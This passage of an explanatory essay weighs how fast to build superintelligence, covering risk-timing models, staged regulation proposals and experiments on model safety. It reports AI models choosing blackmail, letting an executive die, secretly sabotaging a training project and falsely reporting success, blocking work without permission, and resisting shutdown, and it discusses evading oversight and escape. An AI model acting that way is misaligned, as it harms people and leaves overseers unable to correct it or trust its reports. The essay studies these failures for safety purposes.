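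We can extend his 2026 model by giving future generations increasing weight. With *s* at 0.1 and a starting risk of 50 percent, the best wait is about 9.5 years if only living people count. It rises to about 17.5 years if the whole future after a successful launch counts as much as the long lives of everyone alive today, and to about 71 years if that future counts a hundred times as much as those lives. These figures do not include the risk that something else destroys humanity during the wait.

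That possibility limits how long even people who care mostly about the future should wait. Bostrom cites a 2021 model by Binder, which weighs the danger of launching superintelligence against the danger that humanity dies out first from another cause. The rule has the same form as before, but the yearly chance of extinction replaces the yearly chance that one person dies. If this background risk is 0.1 percent a year and *s* is 0.1, people should wait until the launch risk falls to about 1 percent, which takes about 39 years if it starts at 50 percent. An average person who cared only about their own life would launch at 19 percent, so a self-interested developer could accept far more risk than is best for humanity.

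If other extinction risks are high enough, delaying AI could be more dangerous than developing it quickly. *Differential technological development*, an early attempt to compare these risks, applied a simple model to a survey of participants at a 2008 conference on global catastrophes. It found that faster AI development could easily reduce humanity's total risk of extinction, because advanced AI might protect people from the other risks. The result depends on guesses that one group of conference participants made long before today's AI systems existed.

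Background risk also affects how much the future is worth. If civilisation had a 20 percent chance of ending every century, surviving one particular danger would gain it only about five more centuries on average, far less than a billion years. *Summary: High Risk, Low Reward* uses this argument to dispute that preventing extinction is overwhelmingly valuable, but accepts that it could be if people can later eliminate most of the risks. Anyone who expects a well-aligned superintelligence to do that has a strong reason to want one eventually, and an equally strong reason not to make failure more likely by rushing.

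### Economic growth and gradual adoption

Economists have studied a similar choice. As Bostrom summarises it, Charles Jones's *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024) examines how long society should run AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. The answer depends heavily on how quickly the value of extra income falls as people get richer.

In a simplified version of the model, AI raises incomes by 10 percent a year but carries a 1 percent yearly risk of extinction, and people value a year of life at six times what they now consume in a year. If a 10 percent rise in income is worth as much to the rich as to the poor, each year of growth adds 0.1 to the value of every later year of life. After 40 years, that value has risen from 6 to 10. A 1 percent chance of losing it is then an expected loss of 0.1, which equals the gain from another year of growth, so society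 should stop. By then, it will have taken a total extinction risk of about 33 percent.

If a 10 percent rise in income is instead worth only half as much to someone twice as rich, society should stop after about four and a half years, with a total risk of about 4 percent, even though nothing about the AI has changed. Jones also finds that society should accept much more risk if AI reduces death rates, because a longer life doesn't lose value the way extra income does.

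Growth could also make the world safer. Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2020), later developed with Philip Trammell, suggests that humanity may be in a "time of perils", advanced enough to build weapons that could destroy it but not yet rich enough to spend heavily on preventing disaster. Faster growth could shorten this period. Suppose the period would last 100 years with a 0.1 percent risk of extinction each year, for a total risk of about 9.5 percent. If faster growth halved its length but raised the yearly risk to 0.15 percent, the total would fall to about 7 percent. If the yearly risk rose to 0.25 percent, the total would be about 12 percent. The argument therefore supports faster growth only if shortening the period reduces the risk by more than the added speed increases it.

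In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023), Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman model how quickly businesses should adopt a powerful technology whose dangers nobody fully understands. They find that gradual adoption is best, usually slow at first and then faster as people learn more about the risks. Companies left to themselves adopt the technology too quickly if they do not pay for all the damage it might cause.

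Suppose companies making up 5 percent of the economy try a new AI system for two years before everyone else does. If the system has a serious fault, most of the economy escapes the damage, and people may learn nearly as much as if every company had used it. This is a good argument for gradual adoption when the harm stays mostly local, as with bad medical advice or faulty accounts. Gradual adoption would not help against an AI that could take control of the world even when only those first companies were using it.

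### The dispute over counting only existing people

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom presents a case for rushing but can then disown it by saying that he was only working out what one moral view implies. Häggström calls the passage that limits the paper to the interests of existing people "a kind of deniability clause". He is especially alarmed that some of the paper's cases favour an immediate launch at a 95 percent risk of catastrophe. Without discounting, that result applies when safety research makes no progress, so waiting cannot help. If a 95 percent risk falls by 10 percent a year, the best wait in the same model is 15.5 years.

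Bostrom states in the paper that it supports no particular policy. In replies to readers, he wrote that he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct, and that he sees it as one part of a more plausible mixture of views. He had planned to analyse the impersonal view too, but left it out because the paper was already long. This is a fair defence of studying one moral view at a time. But his surgery comparison and "swift to harbor" advice are much easier to remember than the qualifications, and readers could easily mistake them for a general recommendation.

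Häggström also argues that many existing people want humanity to continue after them, and don't care only about how long and how well they will live. Bostrom discusses concern for other people, but only for those now alive. A grandparent might accept a longer wait for a grandchild's sake, and the grandchild might prefer a shorter one for the grandparent's, so Bostrom expects these wishes roughly to cancel out. No opposing wish offsets the wish for humanity to survive. Bostrom told readers that governments spend far more on their current citizens than on distant generations, which is true, but people can care less about future generations and still want them to exist.

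Even modest concern for future generations would greatly lengthen the wait and lower the risk. One reader tested the case in which people would give up 10 percent of their own life expectancy for future generations. With *s* at 0.1 and a starting risk of 50 percent, the wait would increase from 9.5 years to about 20, and the risk at launch would fall from 19 percent to 7 percent.

The same reader pointed out that the model treats a 97 percent chance of everyone dying as equivalent to the certain death of 97 percent of people. Most of us would be horrified by a plan to kill 97 percent of humanity so that the rest could live for 1,400 years. For anyone who cares about future generations, the gamble is even worse, because the plan would leave survivors who could have children. Bostrom replied that deliberately killing people at random may be morally different from letting technology advance,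 and that some people object to unequal outcomes as well as unequal chances. Those are reasons to judge the two cases differently, but they don't address the permanence of extinction.

Häggström also complains that the paper never mentions consent. He thinks that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but that developers should have the support of at least a solid majority of the world's population before they build superintelligence. An average cannot show whether people would consent, because their interests differ. When *s* is 0.1 and the risk starts at 50 percent, the timing rule gives a best wait of less than a month for someone who can expect ten more years of life, and about 13 years for someone who can expect 60. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst-off would favour an earlier launch, since people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and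 less time to wait. But they too might object to someone else taking that risk for them.

The models also leave out some possible outcomes. In them, people either die or live much longer, and Bostrom assumes that life after a successful launch has positive value. But an AI that obeyed a dictator could keep people alive for centuries in conditions they would not choose. Living longer would then be bad for them, and there would be no case for hurrying.

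### The inputs that decide the result

Bostrom's figure of 1,400 years, which readers have criticized as arbitrary, has little effect on the timing rule when every year counts equally. With *s* at 0.1 and a starting risk of 50 percent, raising it to a million years shortens the best wait only from 9.5 years to 9.2, and lowering it to 200 lengthens the wait to 11.4. The wait changes substantially only if the benefit is far smaller. For example, if a successful launch gave people 60 years instead of 40, the best wait would be about 20 years.

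The death rate before launch matters more. The model assumes that 2.5 percent of people die each year, which would be 200 million out of eight billion. The actual number is about 170,000 a day, or 62 million a year, which is 0.8 percent. The model's rate is too high for the near future because it spreads deaths evenly over time, although most people alive now are young enough to have decades ahead of them. Using 0.8 percent in the rule raises the best wait from 9.5 years to about 20. The true best wait would be somewhat shorter, since the death rate of people alive today will rise as they age, but Bostrom's simplification on this point clearly favours launching sooner.

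People disagree far more about the starting risk. If the risk falls by a tenth each year (*s* = 0.1), the best wait is less than four months for a starting risk of 20 percent and about 15 years for a starting risk of 90 percent. Yudkowsky's estimate of more than 98 percent would lengthen the wait only to about 16 years. He would reject that result, because he doubts that work on today's methods would reduce the risk nearly that fast.

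The most important number is probably *s*, the rate at which the risk falls each year, and it is also one of the hardest to estimate. With a starting risk of 50 percent, the best wait is zero if *s* is 0.02, about four years if it is 0.03 and more than nine years if it is 0.08. Nobody can measure the chance that a future AI will kill everyone, let alone tell whether it fell by 2 percent or 8 percent last year. The rate would also depend on how people used the time. If companies just waited for permission to resume, a delay might not reduce the risk at all.

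## Plans for building superintelligence in stages

Under a staged plan, developers may take the next step once they can show that it is safe, rather than on a fixed date. This gives companies a reason to use the delay for safety work, because neglecting that work makes the wait longer.

### How staging works

A staged plan specifies a level of capability, a test that shows whether a model has reached it, and the safeguards that such a model needs. It also gives someone the power to refuse the next step until those safeguards are in place. In cybersecurity, for example, the level might be the ability to break into a well-defended company network without human help, and testers could let the model attack a copy of such a network. The safeguards might include watching for customers who use the model to attack others and protecting the model from theft.

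Developers often learn what a model can do only after they have built it, so they have to require safeguards at a capability level below the point of danger. Suppose AI becomes dangerous at 100 points on a capability scale, developers test it after every 15 points of progress, and a test can miss up to 10 points of ability because nobody has yet found the best way to use the model. A model that scores 75 may really be at 85 and could reach 100 before the next test, so developers need the safeguards in place by the time a model scores 75. If they tested after every 5 points, they could wait until it scored 85. A sudden jump of 40 points would exceed both safety margins, so staging works best when progress is continuous.

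A plan also has to specify which step people can refuse. If they can refuse only public release, a company can still use a dangerous model for its own research, which is where recursive self-improvement would happen.

### Company thresholds

AI companies already use a version of this staged approach. Anthropic introduced safety levels in its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, modelling them loosely on the rules for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two thresholds for each type of danger it tracks. In cybersecurity, a model reaches "High" if it can, for example, automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a High model, and for a Critical model it also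 requires them during development.

The weakness is that the company writes the thresholds, runs many of the tests and decides whether it has passed, although it may lose customers if it decides it has failed. The 2025 framework also lets OpenAI relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This keeps a careful company from falling behind for no benefit, but it lets the least careful developer lower the standard for others.

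Making such documents compulsory may not be enough. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that would be hard for a reluctant company to game. He says that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with SB 53, a California law on frontier AI, but actually uses another, its Responsible Scaling Policy.

### Amodei's five principles

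In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei outlined a law that would take some of these decisions away from companies. He still opposes a full pause, which he thinks is neither feasible nor desirable because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are large, and people can build AI safely. But he wants development to slow down enough for people to steer it.

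His law would apply only to frontier companies and would rest on five principles. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) and Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describe them in detail:

- **Risk assessment.** Companies would assess a new frontier model when they begin training it and when they begin using it internally, as well as before release. They would also have to report serious incidents.
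- **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, national security and loss of control. Regulators could block a model's training, internal use or release.
- **Embedded evaluators.** Independent experts would work inside each company with access similar to an employee's, much as bank supervisors work alongside a bank's staff.
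- **A speed limit on self-improvement.** After training a much more capable model, a company would have to wait before using it to improve future models.
- **Pacing.** Regulators would block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety.

Amodei considered limiting the computing power that companies devote to capabilities, but prefers thresholds. Regulators would have to keep tightening a limit on computing power as methods improved, but would not have to do this with thresholds. He gives no values for the thresholds and would let a qualified government agency set them. States could set stricter rules, and companies that complied with the law could still be sued for negligence.

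The plan depends on regulators getting good information and acting on it. Mowshowitz points out that the major companies already test their models before release, but he worries that nothing forces them to act on the results. He also reports that embedded evaluators have not received the full access companies promised, partly because companies want to protect their trade secrets.

Mowshowitz also objects that he finds no explanation of how Anthropic would discover that AI could not be built safely, even though Amodei says the company would stop if it came to believe this. Thresholds for adding safeguards don't specify what evidence should make developers give up.

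### The waiting period

Amodei wants the legal wait to last 60 to 90 days at first, with an agency able to extend it substantially. Companies could still use the new model for safety work during the wait. As an experiment, Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for each model that advances the frontier.

The wait is meant to prevent "full" recursive self-improvement, which would go on without people taking part or understanding the process. Amodei compares the wait to the control rods in a nuclear reactor. Unlike Fermi, who could predict what each pull of his control rod would do, AI researchers cannot yet predict what their next model will be able to do.

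Suppose each generation of AI takes 90 days to build, and developers cannot start until the previous generation is available to help. With no wait between generations, they produce about 4.1 a year (365/90). A 14-day wait lengthens each cycle to 104 days and reduces the number to about 3.5 a year. A 90-day wait lengthens the cycle to 180 days and reduces the number to about 2.

The real effect would be smaller because work does not stop during the wait. Researchers can prepare data, design experiments and keep working with the older model. Let *f* be the speed of this work as a fraction of its speed with the new model's help. In a wait of *W* days, researchers do *fW* days' worth of work, so each generation takes 90 + (1 − *f*)*W* days. The table shows the number of generations a year when *f* is 0 and when it is 0.8.

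| Wait | Progress depends wholly on the new model (*f* = 0) | Work continues at 80 percent of full speed (*f* = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| 14 days | 3.5 | 3.9 |
| 60 days | 2.4 | 3.6 |
| 90 days | 2.0 | 3.4 |

Fist and Khan, writing for the Institute for Progress, a policy think tank, give reasons why *f* might be high. Even if AI did more and more of the research, a shortage of computing power or data could keep progress at its current rate. In that case, waiting to use the new model in research would slow developers down very little.

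Companies could also get around the rule. Amodei's legal version covers models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a developer might make ten small improvements instead of a large one and claim that none of them counts. The exception for safety work is also hard to police, because a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably improves both its safety and its usefulness.

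But a fixed wait has more effect as AI research speeds up. If an AI could build its successor in 10 days, developers would produce about 36 generations a year without a wait, 15 with a 14-day wait and fewer than 4 with a 90-day wait. Even if building took no time, a 90-day wait would limit them to about four a year, provided each generation depended wholly on the last.

A simulation in Luuk's *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) shows a similar effect. Software agents searched for useful discoveries by testing hypotheses, and the more intelligent agents chose better hypotheses. In a digital setting with quick tests, a highly intelligent agent finished 8.6 times as fast as an ordinary one. When some tests needed slow authorisation, its advantage fell to 2.8 times, because its search had been so short that the delays made up much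 more of its total time. The simulated agents could not bypass the authorisation, but a real AI might try to.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that six more generations would produce an AI that Anthropic could no longer stop. Six 14-day waits would then delay that AI by only 84 days, even if all progress stopped during them. On the same assumptions, 90-day waits would delay it by 540 days. Häggström complains that Amodei will adopt the longer wait only if competitors have to do the same.

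His calculation measures only the delay. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), a Japanese report on the essay, explains that the wait also gives human researchers time to study the new model. Two weeks might be enough to find a fault that shows up in ordinary use, and researchers could then refuse to let the model help build its successor. Two weeks is much less likely to be enough to understand and repair a fault. If a repair takes six months, as in the earlier example of control lag, even 90 days is too short unless the agency extends it.

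### Limits on how far AI may exceed people

A few hours after Amodei published his essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a limit on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they argue that people might be unable to control an AI vastly beyond their understanding even if its developers had aligned it perfectly. Developers could raise the limit as safety methods improve and as people become more capable.

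Altman and Brockman also want developers to show that they have sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. The main requirement at the first threshold would be monitorability, people's ability to see and understand what a model is doing, because models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable.

The proposal goes further than most company thresholds because it would apply to a well-behaved AI as well as a dangerous one. It would protect people against losing control because they depend on AI or can't understand it, as well as through an attack. But it is much less specific than Amodei's. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) quotes Altman calling it "a high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot. UA.News notes that OpenAI doesn't explain what governments would do or what would happen to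 a company that broke the rules.

### Perplexity as a yardstick

To enforce a limit on intelligence, developers need a way to measure it. OpenAI proposes to use perplexity alongside other tests. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Testers show it real text and record the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. To get the log-perplexity, they average the natural logarithms of these probabilities and reverse the sign. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the log-perplexity.

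Suppose a model gives the correct token a probability of 1/2 in one place and 1/8 in another. The log-perplexity is (0.69 + 2.08)/2, or about 1.39, and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower scores mean better predictions.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues that a model gets most of its intelligence from learning to predict a huge body of text, and that other methods mostly make use of that intelligence. *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, from PYMNTS, reports that log-perplexity on the dataset OpenAI tracks fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to below 0.8 as skills in mathematics and cybersecurity emerged. *OpenAI призывает индустрию к единым стандартам оценки и контроля ИИ*, a Russian-language report from kv.by, gives a figure of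 about 0.91 for GPT-4 and reports that Pachocki expects further transformative changes between 0.68 and 0.70.

If these figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability models gave the correct token rose from about 37 percent for GPT-3.5 to 40 percent for GPT-4 and then to more than 45 percent. The range Pachocki is watching corresponds to about 50 percent. Small changes in the score can therefore accompany large changes in what models can do, and nobody could predict which abilities would appear at which score.

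One advantage of a perplexity limit over a limit on computing power is that the score would reflect improvements from more efficient training methods. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers perplexity a good candidate for one of several measures.

Pachocki lists four problems with it himself, which Mint's *Explained* reproduces:

- Companies train and test their models on different data, so their scores are hard to compare.
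- Perplexity does not correspond directly to any task that people care about.
- It misses improvements made after the initial training on text. Step-by-step reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its perplexity.
- Nobody knows the lowest possible score. Some text is unpredictable however intelligent the reader is, and as models approach the limit, smaller gains in the score will correspond to larger leaps in intelligence.

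The third problem is the most serious for a safety limit. A company could stop just short of the agreed perplexity score, then make the same model more capable by training it to reason. Other tests would have to catch this.

The fourth makes it hard to space the thresholds. Suppose the lowest possible log-perplexity is 0.5. Going from 0.99 to 0.91 removes about 16 percent of the avoidable error, while going from 0.70 to 0.62 removes 40 percent. If the true minimum is lower, the second step removes a smaller share. Regulators who spaced their thresholds evenly could let through much larger jumps later, when they would want smaller ones.

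A lower perplexity score also doesn't measure how far an AI exceeds people in the ways that matter for control, because language models could predict text better than most people long before they could do most people's jobs. PYMNTS reports that Pachocki did not set a first limit or a date for one.

### Restricting what AI may do

Luuk thinks limiting intelligence is the wrong priority. He writes an AI's total effect on the world as *IKC* + *KC* + *C*, where *I* is intelligence, *K* is knowledge and *C* is control, meaning the actions the AI is able and permitted to take. Each variable runs from 0 to 1. An AI with the highest possible intelligence and knowledge but control of only 0.1 has a total effect of 0.3, while one with half the intelligence but full knowledge and control has a total effect of 2.5.

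The formula explains his view but cannot prove it, because he included control in every term. Intelligence also helps an AI gain control, for example by finding a flaw in the software that confines it. Restrictions on an AI's actions are a good defence only while people can enforce them.

Rivelli (2025), in *A Soft Landing into the Singularity*, describes one way to restrict what AI systems control. He points out that hospitals, airlines and nuclear power plants use checklists and fixed procedures because people are unreliable. Language models are also unreliable because they choose their words partly at random and sometimes invent facts. He therefore thinks it would be strange to let them run critical systems directly.

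Under his plan, an AI would design algorithms, people would verify them and decide whether to use them, and ordinary computers would run them. For example, an electricity company might ask an AI for a better program to balance supply and demand. Engineers would test the program and try to prove that it could never overload the lines, and the AI would have no part in running the grid afterwards. In some cases people would carry out the algorithm themselves, as strictly as a computer would.

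Rivelli stresses that such algorithms are deterministic, so the same input always gives the same result. That makes them easier to test, but it does not make them correct. A language model that always chose its most likely word would also be deterministic, but that would not be a reason to trust it with a power station. Most of the safety has to come from verifying the algorithms. People may be able to verify a program that controls a dam, but they would struggle with one that sets a country's economic policy, because they could not agree on a precise definition of success or anticipate every situation.

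The plan also sets no limit on how capable the AI becomes. A misaligned superintelligence could hide a fault in the algorithm it designed, persuade people to approve the algorithm, or try to escape from the computer it used for the design work. Rivelli's approach would reduce the damage from an unreliable AI much more than the damage from one trying to take over.

### The AI Nanny

All these plans rely on people to enforce the restrictions. In a 2012 article titled *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity Until It's Better Understood?*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel suggested giving that job to an AI. The Nanny would be somewhat more intelligent than humans. It would use worldwide surveillance and a large number of robots under its control to stop anyone from developing technology that threatened its mission, including stronger AI.

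Goertzel would give the Nanny strong inhibitions against changing its goals, increasing its intelligence quickly or doing anything that a large majority of people would oppose if they knew about it. It would also work to abolish disease, involuntary death and scarcity, so people would get many of the benefits of advanced AI during the delay. This would answer much of the objection that people will die waiting for superintelligence. The Nanny would have to hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.

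An AI that hardly changes itself should be easier to predict than one that keeps redesigning itself. The Nanny could also enforce a worldwide delay that governments might never agree on. But its builders would have to solve much of the alignment problem first. An AI with worldwide surveillance and an army of robots could overpower humanity, so a mistake in its goals might be impossible to correct. Its inhibitions would need to hold for up to two centuries. Whoever wrote its goals would also have enormous power. Goertzel offered the Nanny as an option worth considering but did not claim to be sure that anyone should build it.

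### Who would decide

All of these plans need a decision-maker who can tell whether a step is safe and can refuse it, but they differ greatly in who that decision-maker is.

| Plan | What it restricts | Who allows the next step |
|---|---|---|
| Company thresholds | Release and, at the highest level, development | The company's leaders |
| Amodei's proposed law | Training, internal use, release and the use of new models to improve later ones | A government agency, using evidence from testers and embedded evaluators |
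| Anthropic's 14-day wait | The use of a new model for research on capabilities | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's limits | How far superintelligence may exceed people | Society, through standards that developers share; OpenAI names no institution |
| Rivelli's soft landing | What AI may run directly | The people responsible for approving each algorithm |
| Goertzel's AI Nanny | Stronger AI and other technology that threatens the Nanny's mission | The Nanny, under goals that its designers wrote |

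None of the plans specifies what evidence would justify the final step to an AI that people could no longer stop. Amodei would leave the thresholds to an agency, OpenAI would leave the limit to society, and Goertzel's Nanny would have to hand over control within 200 years whether or not anyone understood its successor. A company's leaders know the most about their models but also have the most to gain from approving them. An outside agency has less incentive to approve a model, but depends on the company for most of its information.

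## Experiments on whether safety methods keep up with stronger models

A gradual approach assumes that faults appear while models are still weak, and that safety researchers can fix those faults before much stronger models arrive. Researchers can test both assumptions on existing models.

### Blackmail in a fictional company

In 2025, Anthropic gave AI models access to a fictional company's emails, from which a model could learn that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair. The model's only real options were to accept the replacement or blackmail the engineer. Nolan (2025) reports in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate when their goals* that Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash chose blackmail 96 percent of the time, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta 80 percent, and DeepSeek-R1 79 percent. Anthropic tested 16 models in several such scenarios.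 In the most extreme one, a model could let a company executive die by cancelling an emergency alert. Most of the models did so when they faced replacement and the executive's plans conflicted with their goal.

Anthropic itself called that scenario "extremely contrived" and said it had forced models to choose between failure and harm. In a real office, a model could object, negotiate or ask someone else for help. The percentages are therefore weak evidence of how often a model would blackmail anyone in ordinary use. But a contrived test can still reveal a weakness, and this one showed that the safety training of the time did not reliably stop models from harming a person once they had a motive and an opportunity.

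Whether this supports the fear that a superintelligence would remove humans depends on why the models did it. Anthropic's researchers wrote in 2025 that the models had calculated that harmful actions were the best way to reach their goals, which sounds like instrumental convergence. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) gives a different explanation. Claude 4's safety training was mostly ordinary chat, with hardly any examples of a model using tools to act on its own. In the unfamiliar situation, the model seems to have treated the emails as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs often do in fiction. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

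This fits Amodei's suggestion that models can learn power-seeking from stories. The two explanations are compatible, since fictional villains also calculate, but they have different implications for stronger models. If the model blackmailed because it was imitating a fictional character, developers can teach it to imitate a better one, but if the blackmail came from skill at reaching goals, it may return as that skill grows.

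### What happened after the fix

The blackmail tests are a good example of how a gradual approach should work. Developers found a serious fault in a model that could do little damage, then largely removed the fault through training. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in the test.

Kutasov and colleagues first tried to reduce misbehaviour by training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting very similar temptations, but its average rate of misbehaviour across three tests fell only from 22 to 15 percent. When the AI in the examples also explained its values, the rate fell to about 3 percent. A much smaller set of conversations in which users ask for advice about their own ethical dilemmas worked equally well. In another experiment, documents about Claude's constitution and stories about admirable AIs reduced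 the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent, though the stories were not written to be about blackmail.

Kutasov and colleagues also warn that training on situations resembling the test can hide a problem. Such training reduced misbehaviour on the test but not in other automated audits. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 this way, and the model almost never blackmailed anyone but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. A perfect score can therefore mean either that developers have removed the fault or that the test can no longer detect it.

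To find out whether similar faults remained, researchers had to invent new scenarios. In one scenario from Lynch, Hughes and colleagues' *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, a model works on a fictional research project that will use training to remove another model's ability to report on its own inner states. The model working on the project has objected on welfare grounds, and the project leader has overruled it. In one run, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly made the training ineffective and reported that everything had gone well. It admitted this only when the project leader questioned it directly.

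Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the project in 11 of 20 runs, and Kimi K2.6 did so in 1 of 20. Ten other models never did so in 200 runs combined. Models more often interfered openly. Nine of them, including Kimi K2.6, blocked or changed the work without permission in 5 to 13 of their 20 runs, but told the team.

These results are not a valid ranking of the models. Lynch and colleagues searched for scenarios that produced bad behaviour and tuned this one mainly on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, so other models might fail in a version tuned for them. With only 20 runs, a model that never sabotaged the project could still have a true sabotage rate of up to about 16 percent, the upper end of a 95 percent confidence interval.

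None of these models tried to gather resources or get rid of people in general. The blackmail is closest to Soares's argument that an AI might harm humans because they could build a rival, since the model harmed someone who was about to replace it. The later sabotage had an altruistic motive, so it is closer to Amodei's worry about an AI that takes a moral idea too far. Both cases show that a model can override the people in charge of it when it has a strong enough reason, but not that a more capable model would have such a reason for killing everyone.

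### Whether models accept being switched off

A model that lets people switch it off is much less dangerous, even if it has other faults. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) examines a study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, which Thorstad considers the most comprehensive on whether models allow this. Schlatter's team gave 13 models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would run a script to shut them down. The team counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer further problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88 to 95 percent of runs.

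The researchers had told the models to solve the problems, so many models may have resisted shutdown because they put the task first. When the researchers told them to allow the shutdown, GPT-5 stopped resisting and o3 resisted 2 percent of the time, but Grok 4 still resisted 72 percent of the time. Grok 4's rate fell to 2 percent only when the researchers told it to put shutdown above everything else.

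A team at Google DeepMind then told three leading models exactly how to comply with the shutdown, and all three stopped resisting. The models also stopped resisting when told they would be wiped and replaced with a more capable system. Self-preservation should have made them resist more in that case, so confusion about the instructions is a better explanation for the earlier resistance.

Thorstad concludes that these results give little support to the claim that future AIs would resist shutdown when they were about to cause a catastrophe. The experiments used only one harmless task, and most of the remaining problems came from one model. He is right that applying results from maths problems to catastrophes needs further evidence. But the results are not entirely reassuring, because someone who needs to stop an AI in an emergency may not have time to find the right wording, and an AI can keep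 going when people want it to stop even if it doesn't value its own survival.

### Supervising a system stronger than the supervisor

As models become more capable, people will find it harder to judge their work. Research on scalable oversight looks for ways for a weaker supervisor to reliably check a stronger system. In an early experiment, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, 2022) had people answer difficult questions with help from an unreliable chatbot. These participants did substantially better than either the chatbot alone or people without help.

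In 2023, researchers at OpenAI tried a different approach called weak-to-strong generalization. A weak model labels examples, and researchers use the labels to train a stronger one. As *Confirmation bias* (2025) explains, the aim is to see whether the stronger model can do better than the weak one. This might work because the stronger model may already be able to do the task, so the labels only need to show which task the researchers want.

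What the strong model learns depends heavily on the kind of mistakes its supervisor makes. Suppose 20 percent of the supervisor's labels are wrong. If the mistakes are random, the strong model may ignore them, because answering correctly fits the examples better than any other simple rule. But if the supervisor always approves confident answers to questions it can't check, the strong model can learn to sound confident instead of being right. People supervising a superintelligence would probably make systematic mistakes like these, because they would share many blind spots.

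*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) studies how the chance of successful oversight changes with the gap in ability between the supervisor and the system. The framework treats oversight as a game between the two and gives each an Elo score, the rating used in chess. A player who is *d* points behind wins with probability 1/(1 + 10^(*d*/400)), so a player 400 points behind wins about 9 percent of the time. A model's oversight score rises with its general ability, except among models too weak to play the game and models so strong that extra ability no longer helps. Engels checked the framework on a version of the simple game Nim, then applied it to four oversight games, including a debate and a contest over hidden flaws in computer code.

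The paper also analyses nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model for the next step. OpenAI hoped to do something similar with each generation of AI. Engels finds that nested oversight works only under some conditions and that there is a best number of steps.

Suppose, for illustration, that people want to get from a trusted model to one 400 points stronger in a series of steps, all of which must succeed. In this example, checking is easier than deceiving, so the supervisor has a 300-point advantage at every step.

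| Number of steps | Size of each step | Chance that one step succeeds | Chance that all succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 points | 36 percent | 36 percent |
| 2 | 200 points | 64 percent | 41 percent |
| 3 | 133 points | 72 percent | 38 percent |
| 4 | 100 points | 76 percent | 33 percent |

Each smaller step is safer, but it is also another chance to fail, so in this example two steps are better than four. Taking the same steps more slowly would not change these numbers unless researchers used the time to improve oversight methods. If they doubled the supervisor's head start to 600 points, the best plan would succeed about 83 percent of the time. People could also do better than the success rates in the table if they noticed a failed step and went back, but they could do this only if they were still in control.

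In the games, unlike in real oversight, researchers know who was lying or where the flaw was, so they can tell whether the supervisor succeeded.

### AI systems that do alignment research

If AI speeds up the building of stronger models, it may also have to speed up safety work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether it could. They used Claude Opus 4.8 to run teams of five automated researchers, and gave each team one fault to reduce in a small open model. The ten faults included deception, flattery, power seeking, making up facts and helping with harmful requests. The automated researchers worked for up to 48 hours, reading earlier work, proposing a training method, trying it for about half an hour on one chip and using the results to choose the next attempt.

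Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap to a perfect score each method closed. Raising a score from 60 to 80 percent, for instance, closes half the gap. They combined results from several tests so that a method scored zero overall if even one test showed no improvement. They also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

The best methods reduced all ten faults. They also worked on a test that the automated researchers had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. For seven of the faults, 28 human safety researchers had up to eight hours each to propose a method. The automated researchers outperformed the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. Giving an automated team a human idea to start from made no difference to its results.

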